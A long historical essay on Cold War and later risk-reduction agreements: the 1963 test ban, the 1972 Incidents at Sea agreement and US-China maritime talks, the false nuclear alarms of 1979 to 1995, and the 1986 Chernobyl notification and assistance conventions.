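The test ban had a longer history, which included an earlier shock. In early 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. It yielded 15 megatons, though the testers had expected 8. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, cites a military analysis which found that a bomb of this size contaminated about 5,000 square miles to a level dangerous to human life. Radioactive debris from the explosion, known as fallout, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died.

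Bravo was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, but it did not lead quickly to an agreement. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests were harmful, although its own studies raised concerns about radioactive strontium in food. In 2001 US government researchers tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

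Public opposition to nuclear testing grew in many countries, and Eisenhower worried about America's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", he told his advisers in May 1954. The Soviet Union had called for a test ban since the mid-1950s. In March 1958 it stopped its tests, which put pressure on the West to do the same.

The three governments first asked scientists whether they could detect cheating. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five. Eisenhower then offered to suspend testing for a year if the others did. Talks on a treaty opened on 31 October 1958, after all three governments had hurried through a last series of tests.

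By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on most of a treaty. It would have banned all tests except small underground ones, which the three powers would suspend while they studied how to detect them. The leaders still had to settle how many inspections to allow and how long the suspension should last, and they planned to do so at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

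The Berlin crisis ended the suspension of testing and, like the spy plane incident before it, set the test ban back. Khrushchev resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the confrontation over the status of West Berlin, and Kennedy followed with underground tests two weeks later. In October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton device, according to ADST (2016), an oral history archive of American diplomacy. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

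### The dispute over inspections

Negotiators disagreed most about underground tests, because a small one could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. According to a government history from the Johnson years in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), the United States held that seismic signals alone could not identify a significant number of these events, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. The Soviet Union replied that each country's own instruments were enough.

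American doubts grew during the talks. In early 1959 Eisenhower's science advisers announced, based on recent underground tests, that many more earthquakes would be indistinguishable from explosions than the Geneva experts had thought. The Soviet delegation disputed the figures and was right, because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The work was so secret that the error wasn't discovered for years.

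Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a US defence research institute, also warned that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. A review panel calculated that muffling a 10-kiloton bomb would take a hole of about a million cubic metres. The panel doubted that anyone would dig one, but it could find no error in the theory.

The two sides also reached their numbers in different ways. American officials estimated the number of suspicious events each year and proposed to inspect a fifth of them, or about 20. They wanted to make cheating risky and did not expect to catch every violation. Khrushchev considered inspection unnecessary and offered a few visits as a political concession. He also suspected that inspectors would spy, and he wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

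| Date | Annual inspections the West wanted | Annual inspections Moscow offered |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | None by the end of the year |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Khrushchev's inspection offer of December 1962, made after the missile crisis, rested partly on a misunderstanding. He believed that an American ambassador, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet minister that two to four inspections might be enough. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Khrushchev thought he had met the American terms, while Kennedy thought Moscow had returned to an old offer.

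In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a single quota of inspections covering several years. Their letter, in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), also described a deadlock over procedure. Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number of inspections before the details, and the Western leaders wanted to settle the details first. Kennedy was privately willing to accept six inspections, or even five, but Moscow would not go above three.

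A narrower treaty avoided the dispute over inspections. In 1959 and 1961 the United States had suggested banning tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and in August 1962, two months before the crisis, it presented a draft treaty with Britain. Outsiders could detect these tests much more easily than underground ones. An explosion in the air, for example, releases debris that drifts across borders, where other countries' aircraft can collect it. With underground tests left out of the treaty, no government had to admit inspectors or argue about how many to accept. Khrushchev rejected this kind of ban until the late spring of 1963.

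### From the June speech to the Senate vote

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy gave a speech at American University in Washington that called for lower tensions and a new effort on the test ban. He said the superpowers shared an interest in avoiding war. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. Secret messages between Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev had helped the three governments agree to send senior negotiators to Moscow.

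Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, with Averell Harriman representing the United States and Lord Hailsham representing Britain. Soviet negotiators wanted to link the test ban to a non-aggression pact between East and West. Harriman and Hailsham listened politely but concentrated on the text banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The negotiators finished it before the end of the month, and ministers signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August.

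Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had argued in April that only tests "in all environments" could preserve American superiority. On 9 July, before Harriman left for Moscow, Kennedy discussed their opposition in a private meeting that he taped, according to the Acronym Institute (2007), a disarmament research group. The Joint Chiefs approved the treaty after the White House accepted their conditions on further testing and on better equipment to detect Soviet violations.

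The administration also lobbied doubtful Republicans and campaigned for public support. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. It entered into force on 10 October 1963, two months after signature and less than a year after the crisis.

### How much the crisis caused

There is a strong case that the crisis led to the hotline. It exposed the problem the hotline was meant to fix, and within six months the Soviet Union accepted it as a separate measure, having previously tied it to general disarmament. Specialists already knew of the danger, but the crisis made it real to two leaders who could act on a simple, inexpensive proposal.

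The crisis's role in the test ban is harder to judge. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, treats the hotline and the test ban as first responses to the crisis and as groundwork for the nuclear treaties of the following decade. Burr and Montford start their account in the 1950s and give more space to fallout, the spread of nuclear weapons and the dispute over verification. They accept that the crisis made both sides more interested in a treaty, but they credit the secret messages and the June speech with ending the deadlock.

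The leaders' words support a link between the crisis and the test ban. Kennedy listed a test ban among his priorities in his 28 October letter welcoming the end of the crisis. Khrushchev wrote in December that settling the crisis had made it possible to solve "a far simpler question", ending nuclear tests. In a private letter published by the National Security Archive, he also warned Kennedy that such a crisis "may repeat again". However, leaders who wanted a treaty for other reasons also had a motive to present it as a lesson of Cuba.

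The leaders' actions after the crisis suggest a smaller effect. Within two months Khrushchev again accepted inspections in principle, but the two sides never closed the gap between the three a year he offered and the seven the Americans wanted. He also kept refusing the partial ban for about half a year, although the text had been available since August. If fear of war had been enough, he could have accepted it that winter.

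Khrushchev's growing quarrel with China helps explain the timing. Chinese leaders were developing their own bomb and saw the test ban as a move against them. Their talks with Soviet leaders in Moscow in July 1963, at about the same time as Harriman's, went badly. Harriman thought that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate China as a country that refused to cooperate on an emotional subject. Soviet leaders were also anxious to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons.

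Kennedy had similar motives. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and he hoped that a ban would put pressure on China. He told Harriman to find out whether Moscow would consider joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev did not respond. The Cuban crisis and the Sino-Soviet quarrel were partly connected causes of the ban, because Beijing had attacked Khrushchev for backing down over Cuba.

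Fallout explains much of the treaty's form and popularity. It gave people in many countries a reason to want an end to tests in the air, whatever they thought about the arms race, and the new tests of 1961 and 1962 had added to their concern. On this evidence, the crisis probably brought the treaty forward by making both leaders more willing to work on it. The treaty's text did not come from the crisis, however, and nobody can say how long the treaty would have taken without it.

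### What the treaty left out

Testing moved underground and continued for decades, an outcome the Joint Chiefs had in effect secured by making their support conditional on a continued test programme. After the treaty, the United States carried out roughly 700 underground tests before stopping in 1992, and the Soviet Union carried out nearly 500 before stopping in 1990. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, judges that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

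The treaty also prohibited underground explosions that sent radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that gases and particles from American and Soviet tests sometimes crossed borders anyway, and that the two governments avoided publicly criticising each other over possible violations.

More than 100 countries signed the treaty, but France and China refused. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. France conducted about 50 in the South Pacific. But the United States and the Soviet Union, which had done most of the atmospheric testing, had stopped, and Burr and Montford consider this a major success for public health.

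Negotiators did not finish a comprehensive test ban until 1996. By then seismologists could detect explosions above one kiloton with high probability, so the technical argument that had divided Kennedy and Khrushchev was much weaker. The United States and China signed the treaty but have not ratified it, and it has not entered into force.

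## Naval collisions and false nuclear alarms

After the Cuban Missile Crisis, American and Soviet forces had several near-misses that involved no confrontation between their leaders. Warships collided, and warning computers falsely reported missile attacks. Newspapers covered some of these events within a day, while others stayed secret for years. The collisions helped bring about a naval agreement that outlasted the Soviet Union, but the false alarms led mostly to repairs to the warning systems.

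### Collisions in the Sea of Japan

In the mid-1960s the Soviet navy, which had mostly stayed near its own coast, began to operate on all the oceans. Its ships aimed weapons, fired flares and shone searchlights at American aircraft carriers while the carriers were launching planes or refueling. American jets flew low over Soviet ships. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who had taken part in such encounters as a destroyer captain in 1962 and later commanded the US Navy, called them a "running game of chicken".

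On 10 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer, the *Besslednyi*, tried repeatedly to approach the carrier *Hornet* in the Sea of Japan, and the American destroyer *Walker* moved to block her. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016), an observer counted 14 approaches within 100 yards before the two ships scraped against each other. The next day another Soviet destroyer hit the *Walker*, leaving holes in both ships above the waterline. Nobody appeared to be hurt.

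The American press reported the second collision under headlines such as The Michigan Daily's *Soviet, U.S. Ships In New Collision* (1967). Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested that captains should have guidance on protecting their ships, including the use of weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the Soviet navy's commander, replied that it was easy to imagine what would happen if warships started shooting whenever they collided.

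In April 1968 (March, according to the Federation of American Scientists), the United States proposed talks on safety at sea. Moscow did not reply for more than two years, even after a Soviet bomber flew low past the carrier *Essex* that May and crashed, killing the bomber's crew.

On 9 November 1970 a Soviet destroyer cut in front of the British carrier *Ark Royal* in the Mediterranean. The carrier struck the destroyer, and two Soviet sailors died. The next day a Soviet official told the US Embassy in Moscow that his government was ready to talk. The naval historian David Winkler rejects the apparent link between the collision and the offer, arguing in a talk printed in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996) that "no government bureaucracy reacts that quickly".

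Winkler offers several other explanations. Moscow was about to release an American general whose plane had strayed into Soviet Armenia, and may have wanted to make a friendly gesture. A Soviet captain told an American delegate in 1971 that his navy had put officers in their early thirties in command of new missile ships and was worried about their seamanship. That worry would have grown with each collision over several years. The *Ark Royal* accident could have hurried a decision that was already close, but probably did not cause it.

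### The 1972 agreement

Delegations led by the two navies met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. They reached agreement in two sessions of nine days each, according to Smith in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. President Nixon's plan to visit Moscow in May 1972 gave the negotiators a deadline. One of the Americans later said he knew they had a deal when he heard about the visit, because leaders like to sign agreements at summits. John Warner, the US secretary of the navy, and Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May, and it took effect the same day.

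Its main rules were practical:

- Ships must stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, and must not hinder the other side's formations or ships that are launching or recovering aircraft.
- A ship that is watching another must not endanger or obstruct it.
- Ships must not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges.
- Pilots must approach with caution and must not perform aerobatics over ships.
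- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The Soviet delegation also wanted fixed minimum distances. The Americans refused because these would have made it harder to gather intelligence and might have set a precedent for talks on the law of the sea. The agreement applied only on the high seas and did not cover submarines that shadowed each other underwater. As with the 1963 test ban, the negotiators reached agreement partly by leaving out issues they could not settle.

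Complaints went through the naval attachés at the two embassies, and delegations met every year to review incidents. At the first review, in May 1973, the two sides agreed to extend the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships.

The best-known figure for the agreement's effect comes from *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012), which says that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo takes the figure from an article by a retired American admiral and doesn't say what counted as an incident. In 1985 the navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, though he had an interest in saying so. Relations were also improving in 1972, which may account for part of the fall.

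The two navies' conduct in later crises is better evidence. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo records no serious incident between them. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese search for the wreckage. The United States protested through the channel the agreement had set up, and the American fleet commander recalled that the harassment stopped.

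The agreement did less to stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed as its own. The two governments disagreed about the law on passage through territorial waters, and their foreign ministers settled the dispute with a joint statement in September 1989. Three months earlier, senior officers from both militaries had signed the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (United Nations, 1990), which dealt with risks such as troops crossing a border by mistake.

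### How the annual reviews survived

The annual reviews came close to stopping in 1980. Soviet forces had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and in April the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of harassing the *Harlan County*, a landing ship that was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviet side might then treat the agreement as broken, and that the review was the proper place to complain about the *Harlan County*. Winkler explains in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) that the adviser prevailed, and the Americans showed their displeasure only by refusing lavish entertainment outside Moscow.

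The Soviet navy had its own reason to keep the meetings going. It ranked low among the Soviet armed services, and it was the only one with a direct relationship with its American counterpart. An American delegate quoted in Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) thought his side saw the agreement as a technical matter, while the Soviet officers valued it for setting them apart from the other services.

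Confidentiality also helped. The US Navy stamped papers for the reviews "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", and neither side sought publicity. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler cites an American diplomat who heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promise to punish him. The admiral could hardly have said this in front of reporters. The longest interruption to the reviews during the Cold War came when the US defence secretary postponed the May 1985 review until November, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany.

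Other governments copied the arrangement. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven other NATO members that signed similar agreements with Moscow.

### The US-China maritime agreement

The United States and China signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. American officials avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because they associated it with the Cold War. The agreement provided for annual meetings, whose details the parties kept private, but it had no rules for ships and aircraft like those in the 1972 US-Soviet agreement. The two defence ministries added rules of behaviour in 2014 and extended them to encounters between aircraft in 2015.

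The agreement did not prevent a collision on 1 April 2001 between a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Officials later discussed the case at meetings under the agreement but did not settle the underlying dispute. China objects to foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 miles from the coast, while the United States considers it lawful. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had shared the American interest in free movement at sea.

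In 2009 two Chinese cargo ships, directed by government vessels, tried to snag the sonar cable of an American surveillance ship. Pedrozo pointed out that a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover such ships, and he opposed giving China a version of the 1972 agreement. He also feared that such an agreement would raise the Chinese navy's standing and help it win a larger share of the defence budget. Yet that kind of prestige was much of what had kept Soviet admirals committed to the reviews.

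China suspended its maritime meetings with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It was also holding large military exercises around the island, so the risk of an accident was unusually high when the meetings stopped. President Xi Jinping agreed to resume military contacts when he met President Biden in November 2023, and the maritime meetings restarted in April 2024. They have taken place twice a year since, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

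The 1998 agreement is more fragile than the 1972 agreement partly because Beijing withholds the meetings, usually over Taiwan. Winkler thinks it is also partly because defence ministries signed the 1998 agreement, whereas the 1972 agreement was made in the name of the two governments. That explains less and can't be the main reason, since a defence secretary was able to delay the 1972 reviews as well. Another difference is that each side now releases video of the other's manoeuvres, which makes it harder for an officer to admit a mistake in private.

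The latest meeting also depended on relations between the leaders. In November 2026 officers met in Shanghai for three days, the same week that Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. They reviewed how the two sides had followed the rules of behaviour and chose topics for 2027, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month. Neither channel has yet been tested by a new crisis over Taiwan.

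### False alarms, 1979 to 1995

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a large Soviet missile strike. Software that simulated an attack for a test had somehow reached the live display. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Other warning systems showed no launches, and officers cancelled the alert.

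Robert Gates, a later CIA director, wrote that national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was a minute from waking President Carter when he learned that a report of 2,200 missiles was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places the 3 a.m. call to Brzezinski on 9 November, but the alarm that day came in mid-morning, Washington time. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates the call to June 1980.

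The press had the story within days, but *The New York Times* reported, misleadingly, that the warning had not seemed urgent enough for anyone to notify top officials. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then wrote secretly to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and he was especially worried that American leaders had not known of it. Pentagon officials drafted a reply that called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". The State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, Marshall Shulman, thought the wording insulting and warned of complacency about false alerts, but the reply went out on 4 December largely as drafted.

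American officials had reason not to admit too much, because NATO was about to decide whether to base new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. They briefed their allies on the alarm before answering Moscow, so that the Soviet Union could not use the incident to cast doubt on American control of nuclear weapons. Brezhnev's letter might have led to talks on false warnings, but each government treated the exchange mainly as an argument about who was at fault.

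On 3 and 6 June 1980 a NORAD computer again reported missiles that did not exist. Engineers blamed a 46-cent chip, which had put the digit 2 where messages should have shown zeros. The military then set up a separate test computer, which it had earlier refused to pay for, and added checks between command centres. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that another malfunction might cause a false alert, and that safety depended on the people who read the data.

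The Soviet Union had a similar failure on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system showed five American missiles approaching. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction to his superiors, partly because he did not expect a real attack to begin with so few missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov's job was to report warnings, and others were responsible for deciding whether to launch, although Gizmodo credits him with deciding against a counter-attack. The incident stayed secret until the 1990s.

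In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the steps towards using nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders raised the alert of some aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Britain learned of Soviet fears from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for it, and passed the information to Washington. In 1990 a US intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" without meaning to. Simon Miles, a historian of the period, disputes that Soviet leaders expected an attack.

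On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket off northern Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching anything, since relations with the West were good and the rocket soon headed out to sea.

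### Agreements on accidental war

The superpowers already had an agreement on accidental nuclear war when the 1979 alarm occurred. They had negotiated it alongside their talks on limiting nuclear weapons and signed it in Washington on 30 September 1971. Each promised to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Each also had to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if an unexplained nuclear incident occurred, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. No single accident prompted the agreement, although American bombers carrying nuclear weapons had crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968.

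One weakness of the 1971 duty to notify was that the government with the faulty system decided whether there was a risk. Soviet leaders seem to have learned of the November 1979 false alarm from American newspapers. The two sides had nevertheless kept working on such notifications. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a September 1976 protocol that updated their 1971 hotline arrangements and may have stayed entirely secret until 2013.

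Senators John Warner, who had signed the naval agreement, and Sam Nunn began pressing for better crisis communication in 1982, before the alarms of 1983. In September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and they opened one in each capital the following year. Staff exchange routine notices, including the missile-launch warnings required by the 1971 and 1972 agreements, while leaders keep the hotline for emergencies.

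The 1995 rocket is the false alarm with the clearest connection to a later agreement. In September 1998 Yeltsin and President Clinton agreed to share early-warning data, and in June 2000 Clinton and the new Russian president, Vladimir Putin, signed a memorandum for a joint centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would monitor missile launches together. The two countries had already tried the idea in Colorado around New Year 2000, when governments feared that the date change would make computers fail. That fear probably contributed as much to the plan as the 1995 rocket did. Disputes over taxes and legal liability delayed the Moscow centre, relations cooled, and the centre never opened.

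### Whether secret near-misses move leaders

The false alarms allow a rough test of the idea that a near-miss known only to leaders can push them towards an agreement.

| Near-miss | Who knew at the time | Agreement that followed |
|---|---|---|
| US computer alarms, 1979 and 1980 | US officials, then the press and Soviet leaders within days | None known |
| Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 | Soviet officers and their superiors | None |
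| Able Archer 83 | Soviet commanders; British and US officials within months | None directly |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Russian leaders, and the public the next day | Joint warning centre, agreed in 2000 but never opened |

Able Archer offers the best support for the idea. President Ronald Reagan saw intelligence on Soviet fears in 1984 and later wrote that he was surprised many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States. His policy towards Moscow became more conciliatory that year, although the exercise had caused no public alarm. But he had called for improvements to the hotline in May 1983, months before Able Archer, and gave his best-known conciliatory speech in January 1984, before the fullest intelligence reports reached him. The exercise may have strengthened a change that had already begun.

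The 1976 protocol shows that two rivals can secretly agree on a text about nuclear incidents. Governments may have made other agreements that are still secret, so the "none" entries in the table could be wrong.

A near-miss can prompt a safety agreement only if someone with the power to negotiate learns of it. Petrov's alarm was kept secret, and the Soviet officers who knew about it had good reason to treat it as an embarrassing technical fault. American officials had not heard of the alarm, so they could not have proposed a remedy.

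It is harder to explain by secrecy why the American false alarms led to no negotiation, because Carter, Brezhnev and newspaper readers all knew about them. American officials could fix their own computers without Moscow's help, and negotiating would have meant discussing the faults of a warning system with the country it monitored. At sea, neither navy could solve the problem alone, because even a careful captain could collide with a careless one.

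## Chernobyl and the nuclear accident conventions

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, made worse by faulty equipment and operators' mistakes, melted part of a reactor's core. Very little radioactive material escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. Three governments proposed a treaty in response, but none was adopted. Seven years later the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread fallout over much of Europe, and governments adopted two treaties within five months.

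### Three Mile Island and the choice of guidelines

Foreign governments mainly tried to learn from the 1979 accident. France and the Netherlands sent observers, and the US State Department passed reports from the American regulator to many countries, according to The Option Space. The American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect plants and compare their performance. In June 1979, the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that directs the agency between its annual conferences, agreed to add emergency assistance and the exchange of safety information to the agency's work. From 1982 the agency sent teams to review the safety of plants at their governments' request, and in 1983 it started a system for reporting incidents.

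*The Option Space* argues that no treaty followed Three Mile Island because the accident harmed nobody abroad and exposed faults in American regulation rather than a gap in international law. The first reason is convincing, but the second is not, because some governments did see a gap. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States jointly asked the IAEA Board to have government representatives prepare a convention on nuclear safety and mutual emergency assistance, as IAEA lawyers record in *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006).

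The Board chose a weaker course. Its resolution of 24 February 1982 asked a group of experts to study "the most appropriate means" of meeting the need for mutual assistance. Experts from 31 states met for five days that summer and recommended guidelines. The IAEA lawyers explain that governments recognised the benefits of a binding agreement but expected the negotiation to take a long time, so they first wanted advisory rules that diplomats could use later in any treaty negotiations.

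From 1959 the IAEA had a plan for helping members after radiation accidents, and four Nordic countries signed an assistance agreement with the agency in 1963. Work on a wider treaty in the mid-1960s failed, and by early 1967 the agency's Board had concluded that one was unattainable. That year the agency circulated model agreements for states to adapt. According to Watanabe's article *Multilateral conventions*, in the IAEA's own magazine, several European neighbours signed bilateral agreements on notification and assistance from 1977. Governments that shared a border with a nuclear state could therefore arrange both without waiting for a wider treaty.

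The IAEA published the first set of guidelines, *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (INFCIRC/310), in January 1984. According to the introduction, governments could copy the terms into bilateral or regional agreements, or a country in trouble and a country willing to help could adopt them during an emergency.

A second group met in May 1984 to discuss when one country should warn another about a nuclear accident. Its work became the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), or INFCIRC/321. The introduction repeats the 1982 experts' statement that an accident near a border "could have serious radiological effects" in neighbouring countries. The Soviet Union took part in both the 1982 and the 1984 meetings, the second of which took place less than two years before it failed to warn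 Sweden about Chernobyl.

### From accident to treaty in 153 days

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected abnormally high radiation. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after Swedish officials pressed for an explanation.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 April 1986 | Explosion at Chernobyl |
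| 2 | 28 April | Detection in Sweden |
| 25 | 21 May | IAEA Board decides to convene government experts |
| 86 | 21 July | Experts begin drafting in Vienna |
| 111 | 15 August | Experts agree on both texts |
| 121 | 25 August | Soviet officials disclose the full extent of the accident |
| 149 | 22 September | Board sends the texts to the IAEA General Conference |
| 153 | 26 September | General Conference adopts both conventions and opens them for signature |
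| 184 | 27 October | Notification convention enters into force |
| 306 | 26 February 1987 | Assistance convention enters into force |

The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the Board's report to the conference, gives the dates of the Board's decisions and the drafting. Experts from 62 states took part. They elected the Dutch ambassador, L.H.J.B. van Gorkom, as chairman, with vice-chairmen from Egypt, Brazil and East Germany. They adopted both texts by consensus, though some recorded reservations about particular provisions.

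Drafting took 26 days, less than the five weeks that Watanabe gives and less than half the 61 days between the Board's decision and the first meeting. The notification text that the General Conference adopted in September is almost word for word the one the experts finished on 15 August, 111 days after the accident. For practical purposes, governments had therefore settled the notification treaty ten days before Soviet officials gave their full account of the accident. They could do this because a duty to warn neighbouring countries does not depend on the cause of the accident.

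The experts also avoided the delay that had ruined the 1914 SOLAS convention. Each new treaty needed the consent of only three states and took effect 30 days later. A state could consent by signature alone if its own law allowed, and several did so at once. A state that still had to ratify could declare that it would apply the treaty provisionally, as Britain, China, West Germany, Poland and others did for the assistance convention.

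The low threshold allowed just four states to bring the assistance convention into force. They were Norway, the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1987). Ukraine and Byelorussia were Soviet republics with their own seats at the United Nations. Only one of the four was a Western country, so the treaty's early entry into force is weak evidence of how widely governments accepted it. Support later grew. By August 1987, 68 states had signed or ratified the notification convention. It now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. States are still joining the assistance convention, among them Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan in 2025.

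### How much was already written

Comparing the 1985 guidelines with the 1986 notification convention, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), shows that the experts could reuse much of the guidelines.

| Subject | 1985 guidelines | 1986 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Release across a border | One that "might transcend or has transcended an international boundary" | An accident that "has resulted or may result in an international transboundary release" |
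| Seriousness | "could be of radiological safety significance" | "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" |
| First warning | "forthwith" | "forthwith" |
| Contact points | Available 24 hours a day | Available continuously |
| Information | Seven items | The same subjects, plus the cause and the predicted behaviour of the release |
| Confidentiality | Recipients should protect all of it | Recipients may use it freely unless the sender gave it in confidence |

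The assistance convention resembles its predecessor, the 1984 guidelines, even more closely. Its articles on control of the operation, contact points, confidentiality, costs, immunities, termination and disputes follow nearly the same order, and its preamble acknowledges the IAEA's work on the guidelines.

The guidelines described arrangements that neighbouring states "may wish to consider", whereas the convention covered every party, however far from the accident, and made the IAEA a channel for warnings. The wider coverage mattered after Chernobyl because the guidelines' most practical test for a warning was whether the emergency planning zone around a plant extended across a border, and no such zone would have reached Sweden.

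The experts also dropped much of the earlier guidelines, which had recommended that neighbouring countries exchange information about their plants in advance, write compatible emergency plans, test them in joint exercises and prepare for cross-border evacuations. None of this became a duty in the notification convention. Governments made the steps that follow an accident legally binding but left most preparation to voluntary arrangements.

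The conventions had sources besides the guidelines. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA collection, the lawyer Berthold Moser traces both to bilateral agreements between European neighbours. By 1986, specialists from many of the same countries, including the Soviet Union, had already agreed on what counted as a reportable event and what a warning should contain, so the drafters could spend their time on the political questions. Even without any model, competent drafters might have produced a short notification treaty in a month, since its core fits into a few articles.

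### The duty to warn

The duty to notify falls on the state where the accident happens, or the state with jurisdiction or control over the facility or activity involved. It applies whether a government, a company or an individual runs the facility. For an accident on a ship or aircraft, Moser takes the duty to fall on the state that owns it or, if it is privately owned, the state where it is registered. If a satellite with a nuclear power source falls to earth, the duty falls on the state that launched it.

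The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross an international border in a way that could matter for radiological safety in another country. The convention sets no numerical threshold. In practice, the government that has had the accident makes the first judgement about whether it must notify anyone, much as the United States and the Soviet Union each did under their 1971 agreement on accidental nuclear war.

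Once both conditions are met, the government must immediately tell the IAEA and, either directly or through the agency, every state that is or may be physically affected. The first message gives the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location. The agency then forwards the warning to the other parties, its member states and relevant international organisations.

More detailed information must follow promptly. The government has to supply what it knows about:

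- the facility and the cause of the accident, whether established or assumed;
- the amount, composition and height of the release;
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it;
- radiation measurements and protective measures outside the site;
- how the release is likely to develop.

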